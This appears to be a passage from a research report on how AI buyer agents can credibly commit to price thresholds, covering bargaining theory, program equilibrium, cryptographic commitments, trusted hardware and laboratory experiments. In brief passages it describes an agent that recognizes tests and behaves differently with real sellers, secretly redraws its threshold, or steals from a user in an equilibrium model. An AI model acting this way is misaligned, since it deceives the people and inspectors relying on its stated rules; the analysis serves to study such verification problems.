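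Suppose the buyer offers 25, the seller demands 75, and both are equally impatient. The seller would make a profit of 5 by accepting the buyer's offer, and the buyer would gain 25 by accepting the seller's demand, so the seller's reputation for stubbornness grows five times as fast. If each side has a 1% chance of being truly stubborn, the buyer gives in immediately about 97% of the time. If the buyer offers 50 instead, the seller would make 30 by accepting, while the buyer's gain stays at 25. The seller then gives in immediately about 54% of the time, or 90% if the chance of true stubbornness is one in a million.

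As that chance approaches zero, either side can secure a price of about 60 by demanding it, because any opponent who wants more must be less generous. So a threshold of 25 that works well against one-time sellers is a poor choice against an equally patient seller that also has a reputation to protect.

If the seller's cost is uncertain, stubborn bargaining can also cause long delays. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, analysed a seller whose cost is either high or low. If the buyer offers a price between the two costs, a high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so its refusal is easy to believe. It holds out for the whole gain from trade, and the delay discourages a low-cost seller from copying it. This happens if the two costs are far enough apart and the lower one is likely enough. The seller may also not adopt a cheaper technology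 because it expects the buyer to take too much of the benefit.

### Handing the decision to an agent

Delegation can make a low threshold believable if the agent has its own reasons to enforce it. In Schelling's example, a car insurer settling a claim can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver can, because the insurer has to protect its reputation for later accidents. A company that runs buyer agents for thousands of principals might be in a similar position, since waiving one principal's limit would encourage sellers to test all the others. Schelling also noted that agents may settle too readily if their pay depends more on reaching a deal than on its terms. An agent that earns a fee for every completed purchase is therefore badly suited to enforcing a low threshold.

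Like a threshold, the agent's contract has to be public to lower the seller's asking price. For example, if the agent must pay a penalty of 50 for buying above 25, a seller who knows and believes this will ask for 25.

Even a public contract does little if the parties can renegotiate it. If the seller asks for 60, the principal gains 40 by waiving the penalty, and the agent has no reason to object. Making the penalty payable to an outsider doesn't solve this, because the seller can pay to have the arrangement cancelled, as with the house bet. Schelling suggested that betting with many people could help, because it might cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

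A principal who can override the agent faces the same problem. Suppose an override takes time and trouble worth *k* to the principal. The principal will then approve any refused ask below 100 − *k*. If *k* is 50 and the threshold is 25, the seller asks for just under 50 and the principal overrides the agent. After subtracting the price and *k*, the principal gains almost nothing. With a threshold of 50, the agent would have bought at 50 without an override, and the principal would have gained 50.

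The best threshold is therefore 100 − *k*, which gives the principal a gain of *k*. (If *k* is above 80, the best threshold is just above the seller's cost.) No random rule can do better, because under any rule a seller that asks for slightly less than 100 − *k* is sure of a sale and earns almost 80 − *k*, which leaves the principal no more than about *k*. If the principal can approve a refused purchase with one click, *k* is close to zero and the threshold gains the principal almost nothing.

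### If the seller can ask again

A second ask does not weaken a binding fixed threshold. If the threshold is 25, the seller can ask for 60 and then 40, but it still has to come down to 25 to make a sale.

Drawing a new random threshold for every ask can leave the principal with almost nothing if the seller can keep asking without penalty. Suppose the thresholds are drawn evenly from 20 to 100 and the seller keeps asking for 99. The agent accepts one ask in 80 on average, so the seller eventually gets its price and the principal gains 1. The agent can avoid this by keeping the same draw for as long as it deals with that seller. The seller can then start at 100 and come down slowly until the agent accepts, which leads to the same price as showing it the draw. The principal gains 40 on average, compared with 20 when the seller had only one ask.

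A buyer that can't commit at all can benefit from the seller's later asks if the seller doesn't know the principal's value. Suppose the seller thinks the value is between 40 and 100. If it asks for 80 and the buyer refuses, the seller will want to try a lower price, and a buyer who expects this has a reason to wait. Fanning describes the Coase conjecture, a classic result that a seller who can make frequent offers has to ask for about the lowest possible value immediately. But if only the seller makes offers, and every buyer can leave for a deal with another supplier that is worth something to it, the seller can choose one price and keep to it.

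Repeat purchases from the same seller can protect the buyer in a similar way. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) studies a seller who offers a fresh item every day to a buyer whose private value never changes. The paper cites earlier work showing that the seller charges the lowest possible value on all but the last few days. A buyer who accepted a higher price would reveal a high value and face higher prices afterwards. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the seller has no costs, a seller who could commit to its prices would earn 25 on average over 100 days. Without commitment, its revenue stays below a fixed limit however many days there are. If its only commitment is never to raise a price the buyer has accepted, it earns about 7 over 100 days.

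This protection may be weaker if some buyers accept every price below their value. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) adds such naive buyers to the model. With only two periods, naive buyers can reduce the seller's revenue when most buyers are strategic, because the seller more easily mistakes a strategic buyer who refuses a price for one with a low value. With no fixed end, the equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away every day disappears. The paper also identifies a family of equilibria in which the seller earns at least a certain fraction of the revenue it would earn if it could commit to its prices, however few buyers are naive. None of this helps a principal whose value is known to be 100, because it has no private value to conceal.

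### Promises that only partly bind

A buyer may be able to commit to a range of actions but not to a single action. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) analysed a leader who publicly chooses a set of actions and later picks one from it. If the available sets divide all her actions into separate intervals, she does at least as well as in her worst equilibrium without commitment. Other sets can leave her worse off. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and by the paper's formula the leader earns 0.12 without commitment and 0.40 with full commitment. If her only options are to promise an amount between 1/8 and 1/3 or an amount outside that range, she may end up producing 1/3 and earning 0.08. She avoids the other promise because her rival would expect her to produce only 1/8 and would produce a lot itself.

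A buyer agent that promises only a range for its threshold does no better than one that promises the upper end. If it has promised a threshold between 20 and 30 but can choose it after hearing the ask, it will accept anything up to 30, so sellers will ask for 30. For the same reason, promising to draw a threshold from 20 to 100 doesn't help the buyer unless it is also bound to the probabilities of the draw.

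A promise may also bind only some of the time. Suppose sellers think the rule will bind with probability *b*, and otherwise the buyer will accept anything up to 100. A seller that asks for 100 then earns at least 80(1 − *b*) on average, so no rule can give the principal more than 80*b*. A fixed threshold of 100 − 80*b* achieves this maximum, because the seller earns as much on average by asking for the threshold as by asking for 100. The buyer can add a cent to the threshold to break the tie. The table shows the principal's average gain.

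| Chance that the rule binds | Fixed at 25 | Fixed at 40 | Best fixed threshold | Hidden draw, 20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 60 | Almost 80 | 20 |
| 95% | 75 | 60 | 76 | 18.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 60 | 72 | 17.8 |
| 75% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The principal's gain goes to zero as *b* does because the seller names the final price. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur found that if both sides can try to commit before they negotiate, the outcome instead approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution as their power to commit disappears. This standard formula for dividing the gain from trade gives a price of 60 here if both sides have equal weight.

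The best fixed threshold withstands weak commitment better than any random rule, but it must rise as sellers' doubts grow. A buyer that overestimates its credibility can lose everything with a threshold of 25, while the wide lottery loses value gradually. A threshold of 40 is safer than either. It gains the principal 60 if sellers think the rule is at least 75% likely to bind. The lottery can gain at most a third of that.

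## Theory when sellers can check the agent's code

A buyer with no reputation can still make a threshold of 25 believable if the seller can read the agent's program and see that it will refuse 26. Unless stated otherwise, the item is again worth 100 to the principal and costs the seller 20. The figures for this buyer come from simple arithmetic, not published results.

### Programs that read each other

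A computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to games. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea that Tennenholtz formalized to a 1988 paper by Howard. Each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action or a probability for each action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own program.

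His main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, he earns 3 and the other loses 1. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and earn nothing. But suppose both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns nothing or loses 1. Both therefore keep the original program and earn 2.

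Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what he could get if the others tried to minimize his payoff. Economists call such results folk theorems. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to outcomes that depend on a shared lottery. In one of the paper's games, only one of two players can take a prize of 10. If both players are to get the same amount, Tennenholtz's programs can give each at most 3⅛, while a shared coin toss gives each 5 on average.

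Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other rather than on the price that results from it.

### A seller with its own program

The simplest buyer program is "accept if the ask is at most 25." A seller that can read this program and has made no commitment of its own asks for 25, so the principal gains 75.

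A seller's program can reverse this. Suppose it reads the buyer's program and sets a price of 95 if the buyer's threshold is at least 95, and 1,000 otherwise. A buyer that knows this gains nothing with a threshold of 25 and gains 5 with a threshold of 95, so it chooses 95. The seller's program has to turn away a buyer with a threshold of 25, even though selling at 25 would earn the seller 5. So, like a low threshold, the program works only if the other side believes it won't be changed.

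The outcome depends on who commits first. If the buyer locks its code before the seller writes its program, the seller's threat comes too late, and the seller does best to ask for 25. But a large retailer may have set up its pricing program long before a particular buyer agent arrives.

If both sides submit programs at the same time, almost any price can be an equilibrium under the folk theorem. For example, both could submit a program that trades at 60 with an exact copy of itself and refuses to trade with any other program. Neither side could gain by changing its program alone, and the same holds for any other price from 20 to 100. So a buyer with a low threshold should want sellers to read its code, but it is worse off if sellers can submit binding conditional programs of their own.

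A shared lottery adds nothing here because the price can already divide the gain in any proportion. A fixed price of 60 gives each side a certain gain of 40, which equals the average gain from tossing a coin between prices of 25 and 95.

### When both sides commit first

If the buyer commits to paying no more than 25 and the seller commits to accepting no less than 95, they can't trade. This can easily happen when neither knows what the other has done. Suppose each side's program either insists on its own price or gives way, and they trade at 60 if both give way. In one equilibrium, each side insists seven-eighths of the time. About 77% of sales then fail, and each side gains only 9.4 on average. There are also two equilibria in which one side always insists and the other always gives way, and each side prefers the one in which it insists.

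*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies failures of this kind, including cases where players are wrong about which programs the others will use. Kalai and colleagues think ordinary conversation can often prevent them. A buyer and seller in an estate agent's office could sign any of many contracts, but after talking they will probably choose the same one. Software agents may find this harder. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

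### When the seller's cost is private

Reading code doesn't tell the buyer what the item costs the seller. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) finds that when players have private information, conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome in which no player gains by imitating a player with different information and each gets at least what it could secure alone. The proof that one fixed threshold is best used the same two conditions. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the principal's highest possible average gain is therefore still 25, with a threshold of 50.

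The buyer can do better if sellers can prove their costs. Suppose its program pays 50 to any seller whose cost is 50 or less, and pays any other seller its proven cost plus a cent. The agent then buys every time, no seller does worse than with a fixed threshold of 50, and the principal gains about 37.5 on average. Sellers may not want to reveal their costs unless they know how the buyer will use the information. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, players can choose to reveal private information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. The paper gives examples where this allows full efficiency but unconditional disclosure does not.

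### What a seller has to check

A seller can check a fixed threshold of 25 by finding the line of code that compares the ask with 25 and making sure that no other part of the program can approve a payment. If the agent accepted even one ask of 60, that would prove it doesn't follow the rule.

A random threshold needs more checking, because a single answer seldom settles anything.

| What has to be true | What can go wrong |
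|---|---|
| The draw follows the stated distribution | The agent draws high numbers more often than it claims |
| Each offer gets a fresh draw | Sellers work out a reused number from earlier answers |
| The agent can't redraw | It keeps drawing until the threshold is above the ask |
| The draw stays secret until the ask | The seller asks for exactly the drawn number |

Redrawing is especially tempting because it lets the agent accept a profitable ask without appearing to break its rule. Suppose the agent claims to draw one threshold evenly from 20 to 100, but secretly draws 100 thresholds and uses the highest. A seller who discovers this will ask for about 96, and the principal will gain about 3.6 on average, compared with 20 from an honest draw.

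### Proving that a draw was fair

A commit-and-reveal scheme prevents the agent from changing its draw after hearing the ask. In the simplest version, the agent seals a threshold it picked itself, so it can choose 100 every time. Kalai and colleagues use a jointly controlled lottery, in which both sides contribute to the draw. For a threshold spread evenly from 20 to 100, the lottery could work as follows.

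1. The agent picks a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.70, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It runs both through a hash function, which turns them into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse, and sends this code to the seller.
3. The seller sends its ask, say 60, together with its own random number, say 0.55.
4. The agent reveals 0.70 and the random characters, and the seller checks that they produce the same code.
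5. Both add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. Here 0.70 and 0.55 make 1.25, which leaves 0.25.
6. They convert this to a threshold of 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40, so the agent refuses the ask of 60.

The extra characters stop the seller from finding the agent's number by hashing every likely value. If either side picks its number at random, the threshold is random too, whatever the other side does. The two sides can convert the result to any other distribution by agreeing on a formula beforehand.

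Kalai and colleagues also describe a seal made from prime numbers. Each player submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly tell which, but the player can later prove it by revealing the factors.

The scheme should treat an agent's failure to open its sealed threshold as a final refusal to buy. Otherwise the agent could blame a technical fault, start again and draw a new threshold. The agent might also draw a threshold of 40 and still pay a seller who asked for 60. That seller has no reason to complain, so either later sellers need to see the record or the program must be unable to make the payment.

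A verifiable random function removes the need for a new seal before every ask. It uses a secret key to turn any input into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct.

1. Before any offers arrive, the agent creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key.
2. The seller sends its ask and a random string, which the agent combines with a number identifying the offer.
3. The agent puts this combined input into the function, converts the output to a threshold, and compares it with the ask.
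4. It sends the seller its answer, the output and the proof.
5. The seller uses the public key to check the proof and then repeats the comparison.

For each key and input, only one output passes the check, so the agent can't redraw. The seller's string stops the agent from choosing a key in advance that gives convenient results. Each seller should get only one string per item, because otherwise it could keep asking for 99 until it got a high draw. The main weakness is that anyone who steals the key can calculate each threshold before naming a price.

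### Reading the seed or running a copy

Programs often generate random numbers by applying a formula to a starting value called a seed. A seller who knows both the code and the seed can calculate the draw, so it is no longer hidden. As before, revealing the draw helps both sides if thresholds are spread evenly from 20 to 100, but it can cost the principal money under the rule that limits the seller's average profit to 5.

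The seller could also run a copy of the agent. The copy gives the same answers as the real agent if it uses the same random seed, but reveals only the odds of each answer if it uses new random numbers. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays Rock-Paper-Scissors at random, which loses every time only if its opponent can predict its next move. A copy also lets the seller learn any rule faster, because the seller can test thousands of prices without losing a real sale.

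Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied the case where running a copy costs money. In their example, Alice can trust a company's AI with $100,000. If it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, but it could steal her money. She can pay $7,000 to find out what it will do. In the cooperative equilibrium, the AI steals 7% of the time, while Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. If checking cost only $1,000, she would check just as often, but the AI would steal only 1% of the time.

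Paying to learn only the odds of each threshold is less useful. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues proved that it doesn't help in any game where the simulated agent can see the other player's move before acting, as a buyer agent can because it hears the ask before answering. The buyer would set its threshold barely above the seller's cost, so the seller would again have no reason to pay for this information.

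The principal could pay for the inspection instead. The 2023 paper shows that if checking is subsidized, the simulator always checks and the simulated player gets the full advantage of committing first. The 2024 paper warns that a subsidized inspector may still be tempted to inspect carelessly. This is less of a problem for a fixed threshold, which may take only a minute to inspect carefully.

### When behavior differs from code

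Tennenholtz's equilibrium depends on the programs being exact copies, so a program with one extra space would fail the test even if it behaved identically. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle." They study programs that run each other instead of comparing text, and that respond the same way to any two programs with the same behavior.

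Another approach is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no method can do this for every program. A buyer can avoid this difficulty by keeping its program short, since it is easy to prove that a program that simply compares the price with 25 will reject 26.

A buyer agent built on a language model is much harder to check. Its behavior depends on billions of numerical weights, a prompt that may contain private instructions, and a sampling process that can give different answers to the same message. Lin and colleagues describe such neural networks as opaque to other agents. Even a seller who had the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings couldn't read a threshold directly from them. But if a short separate program blocks every payment above 25, the seller needs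 to check only that program, whatever text the language model produces during haggling.

Testing the agent is a poor substitute for reading its code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that an agent can pass every test and still behave differently on any input the tests left out. Tests deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from real dealings. A buyer agent that recognized a test could refuse a price of 60 during the test and accept it from a real seller.

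Duclaux and colleagues proved a more general result about players who see only part of each other's programs. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the possible outcomes in pure strategies are the same as if nobody could read any code. A buyer therefore gains nothing by showing code that doesn't limit its behavior.

They also measured how much players need to know about each other to cooperate, using a library of eight programs that played the prisoner's dilemma. They varied transparency, which is the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a player's information removes. They also varied caution, which is how sure a program must be, before cooperating, that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. When programs had to be at least 80% sure and the information came from comparing behavior, every equilibrium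 ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

These thresholds come from a small set of simple programs and don't carry over directly to prices. But sellers also need enough confidence before they respond to a low threshold. An inspection that leaves some doubt acts like a partly binding promise, so the buyer has to set a higher threshold.

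The program the seller inspects may also not be the one that runs. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that an owner can modify code after an inspection. Even if the original agent keeps to its rule, the principal can send a second agent with a higher threshold. If the first agent refuses a price of 60, the second can accept it under another name. This has the same effect as the principal overriding the first agent, so a low threshold is believable only if sending another agent is costly or the seller can recognize that both agents have the same principal.

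### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer where, in principle, the machine's owner can't read the data or change the code. It can also show which program is running. Before making an offer, the seller can ask for remote attestation, in which the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The seller then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it inspected.

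Schlegel and Sun report that this protection slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for language models. But attestation shows only which model and prompt are running, not what price the agent will accept, so the payment limit still needs to be in code the seller can understand.

The hardware isn't completely secure either. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that recover secrets from a processor's cache timing, its execution of instructions ahead of time, and its memory access patterns. These leaks matter more for a random threshold, whose draw has to stay secret, than for a published threshold of 25. But an attacker who stole the chip's signing key could forge the attestation for either rule.

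A random rule also fails if the principal can restart the program after an unwelcome draw and redraw as often as it likes. Schlegel and Sun describe one-time programs, which run only once and then delete their secrets, and say that practical versions need trusted hardware.

They focus mainly on agents that can prove they have forgotten something. Such agents could help a seller who is willing to prove its cost to a buyer's program but worries about what will happen if there is no sale. The program could check the cost, apply its published rule and delete the information if it doesn't buy. However, the principal could still run a second agent on another computer.

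### Proofs that hide the rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) use such proofs in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* to let someone commit to trading rules and run them without disclosing them. The other side can still verify the outcome and the incentives the rules create, without a trusted intermediary. They hide the rules because publishing them may reveal private information such as the designer's costs or goals.

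A low threshold can lower the price only if the seller knows it before making the ask. A buyer could seal its threshold, hear the ask, and then prove that its answer followed the sealed rule, but that proof would come too late to lower the price. The buyer can still hide what the item is worth to it, how much money it has, and how it chose a threshold of 25. If the threshold is random, the buyer needs to reveal the distribution but can hide the draw.

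Hiding the threshold does no harm if the buyer changes how it sets the price. Suppose the seller states the lowest price it would take, and the agent buys at its own sealed threshold if the threshold is at least that high. With a sealed threshold of 25, a seller who states its true cost of 20 receives 25. Stating a higher number can't raise the payment, and stating one above 25 loses the sale. The seller therefore does best to state its true cost even without knowing the threshold, as long as it can verify that the buyer fixed the threshold beforehand and will follow the rule. The principal gains 75, but only because the buyer now sets the price and the seller can only accept or refuse it.

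## Laboratory experiments with people

In a reverse auction, suppliers compete by lowering their prices and the buyer purchases from the cheapest. *Secret versus public reserve price in an “outcry” English procurement auction* (Brisset, Cochard and Le Gallo, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the buyer should announce its reserve price, the most it will pay. People played the suppliers in an open online reverse auction, and the reserve price was either public or secret.

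A secret reserve matters most near the end of an open auction, when the supplier with the lowest cost can see that its last rival has given up. If the reserve were public and the price already below it, the supplier could stop there. Because the reserve is secret, the supplier doesn't know whether its price is low enough and has to weigh another cut against the risk of losing the sale. This puts it in much the same position as a single seller facing a hidden threshold.

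In theory, the buyer should prefer a public reserve if the supplier is only slightly risk-averse, and a secret one if the supplier is very risk-averse. Brisset and colleagues confirmed the prediction for slightly risk-averse suppliers. Very risk-averse suppliers bid lower against a secret reserve, but by less than the theory predicts, and the secret reserve did no better for the buyer than the public one. A buyer that doesn't know how risk-averse its suppliers are therefore has reason to announce the reserve, since keeping it secret costs more with slightly risk-averse suppliers and saves no money with very risk-averse ones.

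### A price cap in numbers

In *A Secret Worth Keeping?*, Auer, Friesen and MacKenzie (2026) measured what a buyer gets for its money with and without a cap on bids. They had 64 students play sellers in groups of four. Each seller had five units to sell, with a private cost per unit between $0 and $10, and submitted one sealed price for all five. A computer with a budget of $100 bought the cheapest units first and paid each seller the price they had asked. The groups played 20 rounds, with new costs each round.

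Some groups had no cap. In others, the computer ignored bids above $7.07, and the sellers knew either the exact cap or only that it was between $0 and $10. The table shows the averages per round.

| | No cap | Announced cap | Secret cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units bought | 14.9 | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| Total spent | $100 | $86 | $80 |
| Price per unit | $6.80 | $6.20 | $6.20 |
| Sellers' cost per unit | $4.40 | $3.70 | $3.60 |

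The cap cut the price by about 9% whether or not sellers knew its amount, but the buyer got fewer units when the cap was secret, because some sellers with fairly low costs asked for more than the cap. If each unit were worth $10 to the buyer, these averages would give it a gain of $55 per round with the announced cap, $50 with the secret cap and $49 with no cap. The evidence that the two caps differ in units bought is fairly weak (p = 0.062). Auer and colleagues also ran a version in which every successful seller received the same price, and found a clearer gap of the same size, 14.2 units against 12.9, with little difference in price.

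They recommend announcing the cap, partly because the ratio of what sellers received to their costs rose significantly only when the cap was secret. This is a weak reason. The ratio did not differ significantly between the announced and secret caps, and it rose largely because the buyer ended up with lower-cost sellers. The average margin was about $2.40 per unit with no cap, $2.50 with the announced cap and $2.60 with the secret one. The lost units are a better argument for announcing the cap.

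Low-cost sellers in this experiment mostly did not raise their prices to match an announced threshold. Sellers with costs of $4.04 or less asked for $5.90 on average when they knew the threshold, and $6.10 when it was secret or there was none. Sellers with higher costs, up to the threshold, asked for $6.50 when they knew it, $6.70 when it was secret and $7.20 when there was none. A seller who asked for the full threshold of $7.07 risked losing the sale to one of three rivals once the budget ran out. A lone seller doesn't face that risk, so it has much more reason to ask for the full threshold.

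### Commitments that people sometimes misread

Bagwell claimed that small errors make a commitment worthless. Huck and Müller tested this on students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a game much like the one in his example. The leader could commit or make an ordinary move. If she committed and the follower gave way, she earned 4.80 German marks and he earned 2.40. If he didn't give way, she earned only 1.60 and he earned 0.80. If she made the ordinary move and he replied in kind, she earned 3.20 and he earned 4.80.

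The leader wrote her choice on a sticker inside an envelope. She drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the correct choice or the wrong one on the outside. The follower saw only the outside before choosing. Everyone met a different opponent in each round and learned the true result afterwards. In the sessions without errors, the follower saw the leader's decision sheet.

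| Accuracy of the report | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 75% | 70% |
| 99%, five rounds | 65% | 95% |
| 90%, five rounds | 35% | 70% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 27% | 82% |

The first three rows each come from 20 leaders, and the last from 11. In the end, leaders committed more often with 1% errors than with none. Huck and Müller suspected that players without the envelopes got bored and tried something different for the sake of it.

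Bagwell's argument requires followers to dismiss a report of commitment as a mistake. Across all the sessions with errors, however, followers who read that the leader had committed gave way in all but 16 of 212 cases. Even in the first round with 10% errors, 11 of the 13 followers who saw such a report gave way. Leaders had no advantage at first because they didn't try to use it. Against followers who always believe a 90% accurate report, committing earns a leader 4.48 marks on average, compared with 3.52 for the ordinary move, but most leaders needed a few rounds to find this out.

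The published version of the experiment (2000) tested four levels of accuracy and reached the same conclusion about experienced players. This is encouraging for a buyer, because sellers will probably believe a published threshold even if it is occasionally out of date. The buyer should not abandon it after a disappointing first week.

### Commitments that people see or miss

A pricing game offers far more than two choices. In a survey of experiments on competing firms, *Cournot or Stackelberg competition?*, Hildenbrand (2010) notes that people keep the leader's advantage almost perfectly when each side has two options, but less reliably when each has 20.

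*Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) tested a larger game. One firm chose how much to produce, and its rival saw either the exact amount or nothing before choosing its own. Leaders gained more from moving first when followers were more likely to see the amount, as the theory predicts. Followers who saw nothing tried to guess the leader's output and responded well to their guess. This supports the case for a low threshold when most sellers can see it, and also the warning that the remaining sellers will act on what they expect buyers to do.

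But followers who did see the leader's output tended to produce slightly more than was best for them, which also hurt the leader. Müller and colleagues took this to be punishment by followers who thought equal shares were fair and resented a leader who went for more. Leaders responded by taking less than they could in theory.

In a 2004 laboratory experiment, Morgan and Várdy tested their own argument about the cost of looking at the leader's move. Leaders kept most of the advantage of moving first when the cost was low but lost it when the cost was high, because followers looked less often as the cost rose. A buyer that wants sellers to know its threshold should keep the cost of looking low, but it doesn't have to make looking free.

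People also seem to grasp that knowing less can be an advantage, as it was for the partially informed buyer in Roesler and Szentes's model. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, players could find out for free which of two games they were about to play, and their partner learned whether they had. The results indicate that players understood openly declining the information could change what their partner did. This makes it more plausible that a seller would respond to what it knows about a buyer agent's research, although choosing between two games is much simpler than setting a price.

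### When both sides can go first

These experiments assigned the role of leader, but in a market where sellers can also commit, they don't have to accept that the buyer goes first. Hildenbrand describes an experiment in which 60 students played firms with different costs, and each could fix its output early or wait to see what its rival did. The theory being tested predicted that the lower-cost firm would lead. That firm led in only 31% of rounds, and the higher-cost firm led in 18%. In the rest, the two firms chose at the same time, mostly because both had moved early. In a similar experiment with equal costs, about a quarter of rounds showed signs of failed coordination, and it was extremely rare for one firm to lead and the other to follow.

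A buyer agent could run into the same trouble with sellers that have fixed pricing policies of their own.

### Handing the refusal to someone else

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. The four-step pricing game is an ultimatum game in which the seller proposes and the buyer responds. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often refuse small shares, and proposers who expect such refusals offer more. Responders' readiness to take offense works rather like an acceptance threshold, although no contract or code enforces it.

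A buyer may lose this protection by sending an agent. In *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), people played an ultimatum game through delegates. Unobserved delegation by the responder reduced her share, because her delegate seemed more willing to accept tough offers. The theory of secret thresholds implies only that a hidden rule can't lower the ask, but in this experiment delegating the decision made the other side more demanding.

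The proposer's share rose when she used a delegate, whether she had to or chose to, even though the delegate couldn't bind her to anything. Perhaps a third player made the game feel more competitive, or perhaps responders found it harder to blame the proposer. The second explanation fits better with other experiments, in which people accepted unfair offers more readily when a disinterested party or a randomizing device made them, and punished someone less for a nasty decision if that person had left it to a delegate.

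The delegates in these games were people, and sellers may well expect something different from software. They might think a program is unmoved by pressure, or that its makers built it to complete purchases. A principal who wants to avoid the responder's result should reveal to the seller both that an agent is buying and what the agent's limit is.

### Sellers who would rather lose the sale

In theory, a seller with a cost of 20 accepts a threshold of 25. But some people will refuse, because the seller's profit is only a sixteenth of the total gain and the buyer has openly arranged to keep the rest.

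In the Berlin experiment, followers who could see for certain that the leader had committed refused to give way in 8 of 77 cases. Each refusal cost the follower 1.60 of the 2.40 marks he could have had, and cost the leader 3.20. At that rate of refusal, committing still earned a leader about 4.47 on average, well above the 3.20 from the ordinary move. Committing would have stopped paying only if half the followers had refused. But a follower who gave way still got a third of the money, a much larger share than a sixteenth.

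The pattern across the experiments in Hildenbrand's survey fits this explanation. When firms compete on quantity, theory predicts that a leader who commits fully will raise her profit from 64 to 72 and cut her follower's from 64 to 36. Leaders mostly produced less than predicted, and followers produced more. When firms compete on price, the leader's profit should rise from 53 to 58 and the follower's from 53 to 68. With opponents changing each round, median prices in the final rounds matched this prediction. People seem willing to follow a leader whose commitment also benefits them, but a buyer's low acceptance threshold does not benefit the seller.

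Such resentment acts like an extra cost to the seller. Suppose, for illustration, that each seller refuses to sell below some minimum profit, and that these minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 20. The principal's average gains would then be as follows.

| Fixed threshold | Sellers who accept | Principal's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 18.8 |
| 30 | 50% | 35 |
| 40 | 100% | 60 |
| 60 | 100% | 40 |

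The buyer should raise its threshold to 40, which would lose it no sales. Riley and Zeckhauser's theorem still applies if we add each seller's minimum profit to its cost, so a random threshold doesn't help as long as sellers care only about how much they get.

A random threshold could help if the sellers care about who set it. Suppose they would accept any profitable threshold drawn in a visible lottery, because they would have nobody to be angry with. A visible draw from 20 to 30 would then earn the principal 75 on average, compared with 60 from the best fixed threshold. This assumption probably overstates the lottery's benefit, since the buyer still chose the range, and a seller who notices that every possible draw is low may be just as annoyed. Still, sellers' concern about who set the threshold is one of the few reasons to randomize when the buyer already knows the seller's cost, and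 an experiment could easily test for it.

Resentment should matter less if a profit-maximizing program sets the asking price, and it may also matter less when the buyer is obviously a machine. The sellers in the price-cap experiment knew they were dealing with a computer, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a small business would react to a large company's agent offering it almost nothing.

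### What nobody has compared

The sums in these experiments were small. The Berlin students earned about 25 marks each, and those in the price-cap experiment about 33 Australian dollars for 90 minutes. Turning down 1.60 marks in protest costs little, and a supplier might not do the same when a month's revenue is at stake. But many buyer agents will order inexpensive things, for which such small stakes are fairly realistic.

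Students also bid in ways that a firm could not sustain. With an announced cap, about 11% of bids were below the seller's own cost, mostly from sellers whose costs were above the cap. Auer and colleagues left these bids out of their analysis of bidding and suggest that the students may have wanted to take part and expected the round not to count for payment.

A more serious gap is that both procurement experiments had several suppliers. Competition was already holding prices down, which makes a threshold less important and a mistake in setting it less costly. In the pricing game, only the threshold holds prices down.

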